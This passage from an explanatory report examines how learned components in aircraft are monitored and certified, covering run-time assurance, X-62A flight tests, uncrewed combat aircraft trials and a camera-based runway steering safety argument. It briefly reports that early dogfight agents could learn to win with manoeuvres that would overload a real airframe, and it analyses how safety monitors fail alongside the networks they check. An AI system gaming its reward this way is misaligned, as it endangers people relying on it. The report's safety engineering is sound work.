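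An earlier presentation, Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), is more optimistic. It describes an architecture in which a learned component may behave unexpectedly but cannot affect the system's safety. This holds only when the monitor can detect the unexpected behavior and the backup can correct it.

Run-time assurance has already worked well on a narrower problem. The US Air Force's F-16s carry an automatic system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. ASTM gives this type of system as an example of run-time assurance in which the pilot is the untrusted function, because a pilot may be disoriented or unconscious. The system needs the aircraft's position and motion, a terrain map and a reliable way to climb, but not the reason for the descent.

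### Watching the aircraft and watching the input

The ground-collision system monitors the aircraft's state, such as its height, speed and position. A state monitor limits the consequences of an error, whatever caused it. Engineers can test the monitor like other software, and they may be able to prove that the backup keeps the aircraft within its limits if those limits are simple.

An input monitor is meant to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are data unlike the learned component's training data. One common design measures how far the numbers an image produces inside the network are from those produced by the training images, and rejects the image if the distance is too large. One camera-based system for steering on the runway includes an input filter for a similar purpose.

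| | State monitor | Input monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | Whether the aircraft is within its limits | Whether the input resembles the training data |
| Can be verified by | Ordinary tests and sometimes proof | Tests on the kinds of unusual input that engineers have thought of |
| Misses | Dangers that no trusted sensor measures | Errors on inputs that look familiar |

Fenn and colleagues point out that many input monitors are themselves learned components, so they raise the same questions as the network they check. A monitor may also fail at the same time as the network. Suppose the drone's network misses white gliders against cloud because the image produces almost the same internal numbers as an empty sky. A monitor that uses those numbers will accept the image for the same reason.

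As with warnings of runway obstacles, most alarms will be false if unusual images are rare. Suppose 10 landings in 10,000 involve images unlike the training data. A monitor that detects 90% of them and wrongly rejects 1% of the others will raise 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Unusual images also don't always cause errors, so some of the 9 correct alarms will interrupt landings where the network would have been right.

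The designer can use a separate sensor, such as a light meter that switches off a camera function at dusk, to check for conditions known to cause trouble. Engineers can verify such a check much more easily, but it covers only causes they already know. A separate sensor also cannot easily replace the main one. Fenn and colleagues cite the objection that the main system will surely have better perception than the system monitoring it.

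State monitors therefore provide the stronger evidence where trusted sensors can measure the danger. Satellite navigation can show that a drone is near the edge of a field, but not that a glider without a transponder is approaching, so a monitor for that danger must also solve the perception problem.

### The X-62A

The best-known flight tests of learned controllers used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental flight controls. Some of the software came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program that the US military research agency DARPA began in 2019. In August 2020, an ACE agent defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The program had planned to fly its agents on subscale aircraft next, but skipping that phase saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*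 (2023).

The agents learned by trial and error in billions of simulated manoeuvres. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Training rewards whatever wins in the simulator, so an agent could learn to win with turns that could break a real aircraft. At 200 metres per second, an F-16 has a turning radius of about 450 metres at its usual limit of 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity. At 12 g, the radius would be about 340 metres, which would help the agent in a simulated fight but overload the real aircraft. The developers added structural limits before the flights.

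From December 1 to 16, 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The ACE agents practised close combat, while agents from one of the laboratory's own programs practised combat at longer range. All the opponents were simulated, so an agent could misjudge an opponent's position without a real collision. The agents had to stay within real airspace boundaries.

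DARPA reported no major problems, but it did report "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Small simulator errors can have large effects on a fast aircraft. If a real F-16 rolling at 200 degrees per second stops a tenth of a second later than the simulated one, it will roll 20 degrees too far. The agent then issues its next command from an attitude it may rarely have encountered in training.

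The X-62A could tolerate such surprises because it already had a form of run-time assurance. Its "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The pilot can also disconnect the controller at any time. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially", then slowly improve. The limits therefore need enough margin for the situation to worsen before the aircraft recovers.

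With the trips in place, the team could change an agent and fly it again within hours. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that engineers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Ordinary civil certification could not keep up with changes at that rate.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to attacks, including head-on ones. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, though Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a higher speed, Mach 2. The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. The Air Force has classified the results of the fights.

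According to Gray, every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. That is good evidence that the school knew how to test unproven controllers safely. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft's front seat in May 2024 (Hatch and Kozaitis, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*). His flight showed official confidence in the arrangement but added little evidence about the agents.

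The flights are weak evidence that the agents could fly without supervision. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software and none had needed a pilot to intervene, the zero-failure rule would still allow for interventions on up to 13% of future flights. The software actually kept changing, so each version was tested on far fewer flights. The fact that the pilots never used their switch also does not show that the agents stayed within limits, because the safety trips work without it. An aircraft with no one on board would need something else to take over after a trip.

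### Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the April crash

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), that fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. General Atomics builds one, the YFQ-42A, and Anduril builds another, the YFQ-44A. Both are semi-autonomous, meaning a person gives an instruction and the aircraft works out how to carry it out.

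On April 6, 2026, a General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert, destroying the aircraft but injuring nobody. General Atomics paused flights that day, saying in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) that it was too early to speculate about the cause. It resumed them on May 21 after a joint review with the Air Force. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, a fault the company corrected in software. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the company's president later said the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

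The official statements on the crash do not mention machine learning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy software, the "AI pilot" that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing. The autopilot handles the basics of flying and carries out the manoeuvres that the mission software gives it. An error in conventional software therefore probably caused the crash, although a new autopilot could in principle contain a learned component.

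The crash is still relevant to run-time assurance because a backup usually depends on the autopilot. If a monitor stops the mission software and commands a level turn, the autopilot has to fly that turn. An autopilot configured with the wrong centre of gravity will miscalculate how strongly the nose responds to the controls, whether the command comes from the mission software or the monitor. A safety case that treats the backup as trusted therefore needs separate evidence for it, including just after take-off, when the aircraft has little height in which to recover.

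Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the program, said the crash supported the Air Force's decision to accept risk in testing instead of in operations, according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. The aircraft fell in a desert and injured nobody, which supports his view. But accepting risk in testing helps only if the tests find problems before the aircraft enters service. The Air Force cleared the first CCAs for production on June 18, four weeks after the YFQ-42A resumed flying, according to *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Scanlon, 2026).

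Trials since then have relaxed the test conditions in stages. In April, members of a new Experimental Operations Unit flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base in place of engineers and test pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. In July, both types went to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where they operated outside a traditional test environment and alongside crewed aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests collaborative combat aircraft at Creech AFB* reports that operational testers observed the exercise to collect data for decisions about fielding.

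In September, the Air Force was preparing to include CCAs in Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). Late in the year, four of the first CCAs were taking part in the largest evaluations so far (Aviation Week, *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*). A YFQ-42A also fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay for the first time. It fired at a digital target in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

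This order is sensible because each step adds a difficulty while other restrictions stay in place. However, the evidence from each step was gathered under those restrictions. Flying at Creech with crewed aircraft taking part in the exercise is easier than meeting a light aircraft whose pilot does not know the drone is there. A successful missile shot is even weaker evidence that the drone can avoid traffic.

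### Whether a safe backup always exists

The drone's backup is to stop and hover, which works well over an empty field, but in busy airspace another aircraft may be heading for the place where it stops. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so it has to circle, climb or leave the area, and each of these may take it into another aircraft's path.

The German Aerospace Center's ALAADy project studied a cargo drone that ends its flight if it crosses a set boundary, which Nagarajan and colleagues describe as a way to keep it from flying over populated areas. Crashing deliberately is an acceptable backup because almost nobody is underneath where the drone flies, but it could kill people over a city.

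A poor backup can dominate the total risk, because the aircraft uses it after false alarms as well as real errors. If every error that the monitor misses causes an accident, the accident rate is

(dangerous errors per hour × chance that the monitor misses one) + (switches per hour × chance that the backup fails)

Suppose the network makes one dangerous error in 100 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of these errors. Missed errors then cause one accident per million hours. If there are also four false alarms in 100 hours, the drone switches to its backup about five times in 100 hours. A backup that fails once in 10,000 uses adds five accidents per million hours, for a total of six.

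Making the monitor more sensitive could increase this total. If it missed half as many errors but raised twice as many false alarms, the total would rise to about 9.5 accidents per million hours. Busy airspace has a larger effect, even with the original network and monitor. If traffic made the backup fail once in 1,000 uses, the total would be about 51 accidents per million hours.

Backups can also interfere with each other. Suppose 40 drones fly over a city, each switches to its backup once every 200 flight hours, and the backup takes five minutes to fly it home. On average, 0.02 drones are using their backup at any moment, so two rarely use their backups at the same time if the causes are unrelated. But if someone jams satellite navigation, all 40 may switch at once. They will head for the same few landing sites without the navigation they need to find them.

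Perception is the most difficult function to back up. If glare makes the camera network unreliable and the monitor switches it off, the drone still has to avoid gliders. Continuing without the camera is dangerous, and so is landing if the drone cannot detect what is below. Fenn and colleagues note that designers may have to choose between an equivalent backup and a "limp home" capability. If an equivalent conventional backup existed, there would be less reason to use the network.

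A safety case therefore needs evidence that the drone has a backup plan for each place and traffic condition, and enough battery or fuel to complete it. The operator may have to keep clear routes and landing sites available, or ask air traffic control to move other aircraft. If none of these is possible, the drone should not fly there.

### Whether a person can take over in time

The ASTM standard lets a person serve as the backup, and many autonomous aircraft rely on one during flight tests. EASA's Level 2 similarly assumes that someone can override the system at any time. The person still has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the aircraft runs out of room to recover.

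The survey drone has to detect other aircraft at 1,200 metres to get clear in time. If a remote supervisor must first approve the manoeuvre and takes five seconds to do so, that distance grows to 1,600 metres. Five seconds is the time avoidance systems allow for an airline pilot to respond. A slow radio link would increase the distance further.

Five seconds is also optimistic unless something alerts the supervisor. If the network fails to detect the glider, it raises no alarm, and the supervisor can help only by spotting the glider on the video. People watching a system that nearly always works tend to pay less attention to it. The ACE program studied a related problem by measuring the physical responses of pilots in L-29 jets to judge how far they trusted an agent.

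The X-62A's safety pilots were better placed, since they were on board, trained for the task and watching only one aircraft. But if 1,200 miles per hour was the two aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, leaving a pilot who first noticed a problem at that distance almost no time to act. The staged build-up mattered because it let pilots and engineers see how an agent behaved before the passes became that close.

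When one pilot supervises several aircraft, an aircraft that needs help may have to wait. The FAA's criteria for the Wingcopter delivery drone allow for one pilot with up to 20 drones. If each drone needs a minute of help once every ten hours, a pilot supervising 20 is busy about 3% of the time, so most requests get an immediate answer. But if a storm causes all 20 to need help at once, the last one waits 19 minutes.

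A design in an appendix to the ASTM standard avoids some of these problems by using two backups for a machine-learning autopilot. A conventional function takes over first, and the pilot can then disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. This lets the pilot decide what to do once the aircraft is stable, rather than having to save it in the first second. A remote supervisor could do the same for a drone that can safely hover or circle for several minutes, though a drone in busy airspace may not have that long.

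## A complete argument examined: steering on the runway by camera

A person has very little time to take over just after touchdown. An aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second and pointing 3 degrees away from the centreline moves about 3 metres sideways every second, and many runways are only 45 metres wide. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that steers by camera during these seconds, and uses it to test how an applicant could argue that a learned component is safe enough for a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Engineers at GE companies wrote it, and the FAA sponsored it and published it in July, but it is not FAA policy. The report covers hazards, requirements and the safety argument, and includes test results from a trained network, so readers can compare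 the argument with data.

### The system and its hazards

The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera simplifies its images and sends them to its own perception unit, which contains an input filter and a frozen neural network. The filter rejects images unlike the training data. The network uses each remaining image to estimate how far the aircraft is to one side of the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. The flight management system, a conventional computer, uses the three pairs of estimates to choose a steering correction, and the autopilot carries it out.

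The team considers two versions, one at EASA's Level 2, where a pilot can override the autopilot, and one at Level 3B, where no person is involved. The team suggests that automatic landing could serve as a backup if the pilots are incapacitated, as they were on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005.

The hazard assessment considers what happens if each function stops working and what happens if it gives a wrong output that nobody detects.

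| Where it occurs | Failure condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| The three perception units together | No correction data | The flight management system may not find the centreline |
| The three perception units together | Misleading correction data | The flight management system may choose a wrong path |
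| A single network | Error on a slightly disturbed image, such as a tilted or noisy one | Wrong estimates |
| A single network | Input unlike the training data | The filter rejects the image and the network gives no estimate |

The team classes all six as catastrophic, which leads to design assurance level A, but it says it assumed this level "for the purpose of research", to make the analysis rigorous. A full assessment of a particular aircraft might give a lower level. For example, a small aircraft that drifts off the runway at walking pace might only bend its propeller. Assuming level A makes the test harder, because neither EASA's guidance nor the draft international standard yet accepts learned components at that level.

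The table also shows a limit of the input filters. If low sun makes one filter reject its images, the other two units can still guide the aircraft, but if it makes all three do so, the aircraft loses its steering data, which is as severe as getting wrong data.

### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

The team builds its argument on the Overarching Properties, three statements that the FAA and NASA have developed as a possible alternative to detailed standards such as DO-178C. An applicant who shows that a product has all three properties has shown that it is suitable for installation on an aircraft. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, give the definitions, which amount to the following:

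- Intent: the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders need, including what the safety assessment and regulations demand.
- Correctness: the finished product does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning none that would compromise the safety assessment.

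A runway system would lack Intent if its requirements left out night landings that the airline needs. It would lack Correctness if the requirements covered night landings but the network failed at them. It would lack Innocuity if the network had also learned to follow painted taxiway lines, a behavior that isn't in the requirements and could take the aircraft off the runway.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the properties are too abstract to be a complete method of showing compliance. Daw and Holloway see this generality as an advantage for new technology, because the applicant has to propose and defend objectives instead of completing a checklist. The working group behind the properties tried to write fixed criteria for judging them, but stopped after case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies. The applicant therefore has to supply the detail for each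 kind of product.

*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, an earlier report by the GE team (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), supplied much of that detail for neural networks and set out eleven premises. The 2026 report revises the argument for the runway system but lets the applicant choose the evidence. The following kinds of evidence could satisfy each premise at level A.

| Property | Premise | Evidence that would satisfy it |
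|---|---|---|
| Intent | A1: The requirements cover all the stakeholders' constraints | Independent review against the needs of the crew, the airline and the safety assessment |
| Intent | A2: Engineers can verify the requirements | A test plan with a measurable limit for each requirement |
| Intent | A3: The development data contain no malicious or incorrect samples | Records of where the images came from; checks of images and labels |
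| Intent | A4: The design deals with abnormal inputs | A filter design that specifies what to reject and what happens next |
| Correctness | B1: The developers trained the network on the intended data | Training records that match the installed version |
| Correctness | B2: The qualification data represent the foreseeable operating conditions | Comparison with recorded landings on many runways, in all permitted weather and light |
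| Correctness | B3 and B4: The component meets its requirements | Tests of the trained model and of the installed version on the aircraft's computer |
| Correctness | B5: The component handles abnormal inputs correctly | Tests with glare, rain on the lens and camera faults |
| Innocuity | C1: The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component | Independent review and a deliberate search for unintended behaviour |
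| Innocuity | C2: Requirements on the component, or on the systems that use its output, mitigate every failure condition | A trace from each failure condition to a requirement, with an analysis showing that the requirement is enough |

Familiar measures of a network, such as robustness, fall under more than one property. Daw and Holloway place the required degree of robustness under Intent and the tests that demonstrate it under Correctness. Because the range of possible inputs is unlimited, they also ask, under Innocuity, how the aircraft stays safe when an input is unlike anything in the tests.

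### Requirements that a useless network could meet

The GE report's main requirement is that each perception unit compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's during approach and landing. The requirement omits the aircraft's sideways position, although the network estimates it and the flight management system needs it. An aircraft rolling parallel to the runway centreline but 15 metres to one side has an angle of zero.

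The requirement also sets no limit on error. A network that was always wrong by 20 degrees would still compute an angle, so no test result could show a violation. Premise A2 is therefore unsupported, as is A1. A usable requirement might be that the network estimates position to within 2 metres and angle to within 1 degree on 99.9% of images in each kind of light, and that no larger error lasts more than half a second.

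One lower-level requirement is that the training data include "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that can affect the output. A developer who had never thought of meltwater on a runway could meet this requirement without including any images of it. The team describes the requirement as notional and leaves its quality outside the study. That is reasonable for research into the structure of an argument, but an applicant could not rely on such requirements to show Intent.

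### One simulated runway

The network learned from 179,327 images, and the developers tested it on another 26,396. All of them come from a public collection, the *NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021). In the flight simulator X-Plane 11, a Cessna 208B with a camera on its right wing moved along one runway at Grant County International Airport. The camera took one image per second in the morning, in the afternoon, under overcast skies and at night.

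Before an image reaches the network, software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to grey and divides it into 128 squares. It replaces each square with the average of its 16 brightest pixels, which keeps the painted markings visible, then adjusts the overall brightness. The network receives a picture 8 pixels high and 16 wide. Its developers kept the picture this small so that a verification program could analyse the network.

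They trained four networks on one condition each and a fifth on all four conditions. The GE team chose the fifth. The test loss is the average squared error in position plus the average squared error in angle, so lower is better.

| Network trained on | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
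| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

If the position is in metres and accounts for nearly all the loss, the chosen network has a typical error of 4 metres at night, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 metres in the other conditions. Averaging the loss over all the test images would give about 6.4 and hide this difference. The night average of 15.7 could also hide a few very large errors. It would be about the same if the estimate were about 4 metres off in every image, or if it were 12.5 metres off in one image in ten and exact in the rest. The second pattern would be far more dangerous if the large errors came in consecutive images.

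More night images of the same kind might not help much. The training set already contains 45,118 of them, slightly more than for any other condition, and even the network trained only on night images has a loss of 21.6 on the night test. The small grey images may contain too little information in the dark. A better camera or larger images might help, but the developers would have to train and test a different network.

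The chosen network's training data included all four conditions, so the test measures how well it handles new images of familiar light on a familiar runway. The results are therefore weaker evidence that it generalises across different conditions than Paul and colleagues suggest. The three networks trained without night images give a better idea of the effect of an unfamiliar condition. Their losses were 21 to 67 times higher on the night test than in the light they were trained on. These data don't show whether a different runway would have a smaller effect. A real runway may have rubber deposits, patched concrete, snow, faded paint or different markings, and the camera lens may be wet.

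The earlier GE report separates development data, which the developers may divide into training and test sets, from qualification data, which a logically independent activity uses to judge the finished component. By that definition, the 26,396 test images are development data. The runway system has no qualification data, so premise B2 has no support yet. The number of test images is also misleading because they repeatedly show the same runway. Pai's calculation for airport signs required almost exactly that many images, but it assumed they were independent.

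The simulated camera was on the right wing, while the proposed system also has cameras on the nose and left wing. Suppose each wing camera is 5 metres from the middle of the aircraft. When the aircraft is on the centreline, the left camera has the view the right camera would have if the aircraft were 10 metres further left. A network trained on right-wing images would therefore misplace the aircraft by 10 metres when given left-wing images, or by 5 metres when given nose images. A fixed correction might remove most of this error, but the cameras also capture different parts of the aircraft, shadows and reflections. Each camera position needs its own test images, and probably its own training.

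### Stress tests, a proof and real video

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) studied the same task in more depth in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, also using a camera on the right wing. They designed the small picture and a network of similar size. In 400 simulated runs between 9 am and 3 pm, their aircraft was never more than about 1 metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. They then used adaptive stress testing to search for a series of small image changes that would steer it off course.

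A carefully chosen series of changes to each pixel, of up to 2.8% of the brightness range, was enough to push the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline. Random changes of up to 3.5% never pushed it past 5 metres, so ordinary noise tests would have missed the weakness. The failures occurred when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. The chosen series is unlikely to arise by chance, but the search gave engineers a specific place to look for errors with natural causes, such as skid marks and puddles.

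In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) verified a steering network on more than small changes to a single image. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce runway images from the aircraft's position, its angle and two numbers for other variations, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. They then joined the generator to the steering network, which gave a system with only four inputs that a verifier could analyse. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the centre within a few seconds, for every image that the generator can produce.

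The proof is useful evidence for Correctness, but its value depends on how well the generator covers real images. The generator learned from 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of the same simulated runway. The team measured how closely the generator could reproduce those images, but not whether it could reproduce images from another airport. The proof and the stress tests also assume a taxi speed of 5 metres per second, far slower than an aircraft moves just after touchdown.

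Horn and Brown's *Computer Vision Dataset for Aircraft Taxi Operations* describes more than 33 hours of real forward-facing video from 22 airports, with matching flight data. Testing a nose-camera network on this video would show how it performs on real surfaces and in real light. However, the aircraft in the video are taxiing, so testing the landing roll would still require separate recordings.

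### When three networks agree and are wrong

A network will sometimes make an error on an ordinary image that its input filter correctly accepts. A single perception unit has nothing to check the network's answer against, so the GE team included three units and required the flight management system to announce a failure when the estimates from all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Premise C2 had originally accepted only requirements on the learned component itself, so the team widened it to allow this solution.

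The rule works reasonably well when errors are unrelated. If one network is wrong, the other two networks' estimates still agree, and the flight management system can use them. If two are wrong for different reasons, all three estimates will probably differ, and the system then signals a failure.

But suppose a strip of tar, 4 metres left of the centreline, shines brightly in low sun. If all three networks follow the tar, their estimates agree and the system gives no warning while the aircraft steers left. The rule also fails if two networks follow the tar and the third is right, because a majority vote would reject the correct estimate.

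Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can remove most of the benefit of having three units. Suppose each network makes a dangerous error on one landing in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two networks are wrong on the same landing is

3 × (1/1,000)² × (999/1,000) + (1/1,000)³ ≈ 3 in 1,000,000

If a tenth of each network's errors have a cause that affects all three, these shared errors alone occur on one landing in 10,000. That is about 33 times as often as at least two networks would be wrong if their errors were independent. Even if only 1% of the errors are shared, at least two networks are wrong on about 13 landings in a million. Adding a fourth or fifth network of the same kind would not reduce the shared errors.

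The difference is even larger when the target is one in a billion landings. If errors are independent, each network can be wrong once in about 55,000 landings, which developers could demonstrate with about 165,000 error-free landings. If a tenth of the errors are shared, each network can be wrong only once in 100 million landings, which would take 300 million error-free landings to demonstrate.

Independence therefore needs its own evidence, and the design gives several reasons to doubt it. The three cameras film the same runway in the same light, and the report describes only one method of simplifying images. If the networks learn from similar simulated data, their training will miss the same cases. All three cameras may also reach a gap between painted dashes at about the same time. According to Daw and Holloway, the safety assessment behind the Overarching Properties must include potential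 common modes. The GE assessment lists misleading data from the three units together as a failure condition but does not estimate how often they would share an error.

A different source of information would help more than another similar network. On a similar task, Collins Aerospace used several different monitors based on conventional algorithms, which engineers can verify in the usual way. The GE design already allows the flight management system to combine the camera estimates with other sensor data. Satellite navigation, if accurate enough, could expose a 4-metre error. So could the radio beam that guides airliners during automatic landings at many airports, but the ten-cycle rule uses neither source.

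### Making the ten-cycle rule usable

Even if the networks' errors are unrelated, the rule leaves out details that affect safety, such as what counts as disagreement. Two networks will almost never give identical estimates, so engineers need to set a tolerance. If errors at night are independent and typically 4 metres, two estimates will typically differ by almost 6 metres. With a tolerance of 2 metres, many sound pairs would count as disagreeing. A tolerance of 6 metres would accept a pair in which one estimate is exact and the other is 6 metres out.

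The rule does not give the length of a cycle either. At the data set's rate of one image per second, ten cycles last 10 seconds. An aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second and pointing 2 degrees off the centreline would drift about 10 metres in that time. At 20 images per second, the delay would be half a second and the drift about half a metre. Because the rule requires consecutive cycles of disagreement, the system would also never announce a failure if the estimates disagreed for nine cycles, agreed by chance for one and then disagreed for another nine.

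After the announcement, something still has to steer the aircraft. A pilot may be able to take over in the Level 2 version, but the Level 3B version has no pilot, and losing steering is itself a catastrophic failure condition. The announcement would therefore have to trigger a backup that does not depend on the three camera networks, such as radio-beam guidance.

### One approval for learned and conventional parts

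The GE team calls its plan hybrid certification. The applicant treats the input filter and network as one learned component and uses the Overarching Properties to assess only that component. The applicant can assess most of the aircraft, including the cameras, flight management system, autopilot and computers, with existing standards, such as DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

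The plan depends on assumptions about how the parts work together. For example, the team places the image processing inside the camera unit and assumes that ordinary methods will verify it. The processing must be the same in development, qualification and flight. Suppose the supplier of the camera software moves the edge of the crop by 16 pixels. Each square in the processed image is 16 pixels wide, so the runway would shift by a whole column in a picture with only 16 columns. The aircraft would steer to one side even if the camera software and the network had each passed their own tests.

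The ten-cycle rule creates a similar gap on the output side. To show Innocuity, the learned component's argument has to establish that suitable requirements on the flight management system exist. Engineers then verify under DO-178C that the software meets them. Proving that the software counts ten cycles correctly would not show that waiting ten cycles is safe. Someone has to be responsible for the claim that the requirement is sufficient, and that claim belongs in the safety assessment of the whole system.

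Common-cause failure belongs there too. An applicant could write a sound argument for each of the three perception units without noticing that the units make the same errors. The rules for the Overarching Properties partly guard against this by requiring the product to work correctly as part of the integrated system or in a representative environment. For the runway system, that would mean testing all three cameras together on the same landings and recording how often their errors coincide.

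### A sound form and missing evidence

An argument has a sound form if its conclusion follows whenever its premises are true, but only evidence can show whether they are true. The argument for Innocuity is an example. Engineers cannot identify which parts of a network go beyond the requirements, so the team argues indirectly. If the safety assessment has identified every failure condition (C1) and requirements mitigate every one (C2), then no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact.

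This reasoning is valid if the mitigations work, but C1 is nearly as hard to establish as the conclusion. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that, for such systems in real environments, it is hard to prove mathematically that every possible failure condition has been identified. They state that their list is not exhaustive, so C1 is not satisfied for the runway system as published. The team also concedes in its 2023 report that B2 may be impossible to guarantee when operating conditions vary continuously, as light and position on a runway do.

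How much evidence is available depends more on the product than on the form of the argument. Christensen and colleagues could check their collision-avoidance networks at every point of a reference table, which is impossible for camera images. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Späth, Varchev and colleagues, 2025) applies the Overarching Properties to three aviation systems, including one for camera-guided landing and one for collision avoidance. The arguments share some features, but the strategies for showing assurance differ with the technology.

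The GE team's earlier example, a level D monitor for a flight recorder's backup battery, shows that the method can expose missing evidence. One of the monitor's networks was trained on data from a single battery. According to Daw and Holloway, the argument for the monitor could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because the data were not representative enough. If data from a few batteries were insufficient for a system whose failure would be minor, images of one simulated runway fall much further short for one whose failure would be catastrophic.

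Paul and colleagues present their work as a foundation and list problems that need further research. Developers lack good ways to define abnormal images for the input filter, to test whether data are representative and to detect a network's errors in flight. They also cannot yet calculate a network's failure probability as they do for a conventional sensor. Until they can, the safety assessment can include the three perception units in its fault tree but cannot assign them probabilities that support a claim of one failure in a billion.

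## Keeping the judgement valid after approval

Even if every gap were filled, the argument for the runway system would apply only to one set of network weights, one type of camera in fixed positions, and the runways and lighting conditions that the evidence covers. Any approval has similar limits. EASA wants evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", and warns that learned systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality or the model itself. A certificate does not expire when one of these changes, so somebody has to notice the change and work out which evidence it affects.

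### Three kinds of change

| What changes | What fails first in the safety case | What engineers must test again |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings | Stated context and assumptions; the claim that the data are representative | The model on data from the new conditions; the traffic simulation with the new mix of aircraft |
| The aircraft or its sensors | The match between the model's inputs and its training data; requirements that came from the aircraft's performance | The installed model with the new hardware; manoeuvres, timing and backups |
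| The model | Results of verification and of tests after installation | Performance and robustness in every listed condition; the new version on the aircraft's computer |

A gradual change in the surroundings often appears as data drift, where the inputs in service move away from those in the training and test data. Suppose the survey drone's network misses 2% of aircraft in clear air and 12% in haze. If haze affects 5% of flights, the network misses 2.5% overall. If summer wildfires raise the share of flights in haze to 30%, the same network misses 5%. Developers who reported the miss rate in haze separately can calculate this without new tests, provided that smoke looks like the haze in their data.

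Drift can also change the correct label for an image without changing how the images look. For example, developers may have labelled small dark shapes as birds, which the drone can ignore. Once delivery drones start flying in the area, some of these shapes will be aircraft. A monitor that compares new images with the training data may detect nothing unusual.

Fitting a new camera lens counts as a change to the aircraft. If the lens spreads the drone camera's 4,000 pixels over 80 degrees instead of 60, a glider fuselage 0.7 metres wide covers two pixels only within about 830 metres, instead of 1,200. At a closing speed of 80 metres per second, that leaves 10 seconds for a manoeuvre that needs 15.

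Retraining does not change the requirements or the aircraft's manoeuvring tests, but it replaces the model that the model tests measured. The new version can perform better on average and still make errors that the old one did not. For example, if the old version missed 40 of 2,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses 30, the new version may have corrected 25 of the old misses and added 15 new ones, all involving gliders. The improvement itself is uncertain, because if the two versions were equally good, the 40 differing results would split at least this unevenly by chance about 15% of the time. Engineers therefore have to compare the versions encounter by encounter.

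Developers can keep a fixed set of tests, built from past failures, that every new version must pass. This stops old errors from returning, but after several rounds of retraining, passing the tests is poor evidence about any other behaviour. Frequent updates are riskier for a delivery drone over a suburb than for the X-62A, which had a safety pilot and automatic limits.

### A software update in Oregon

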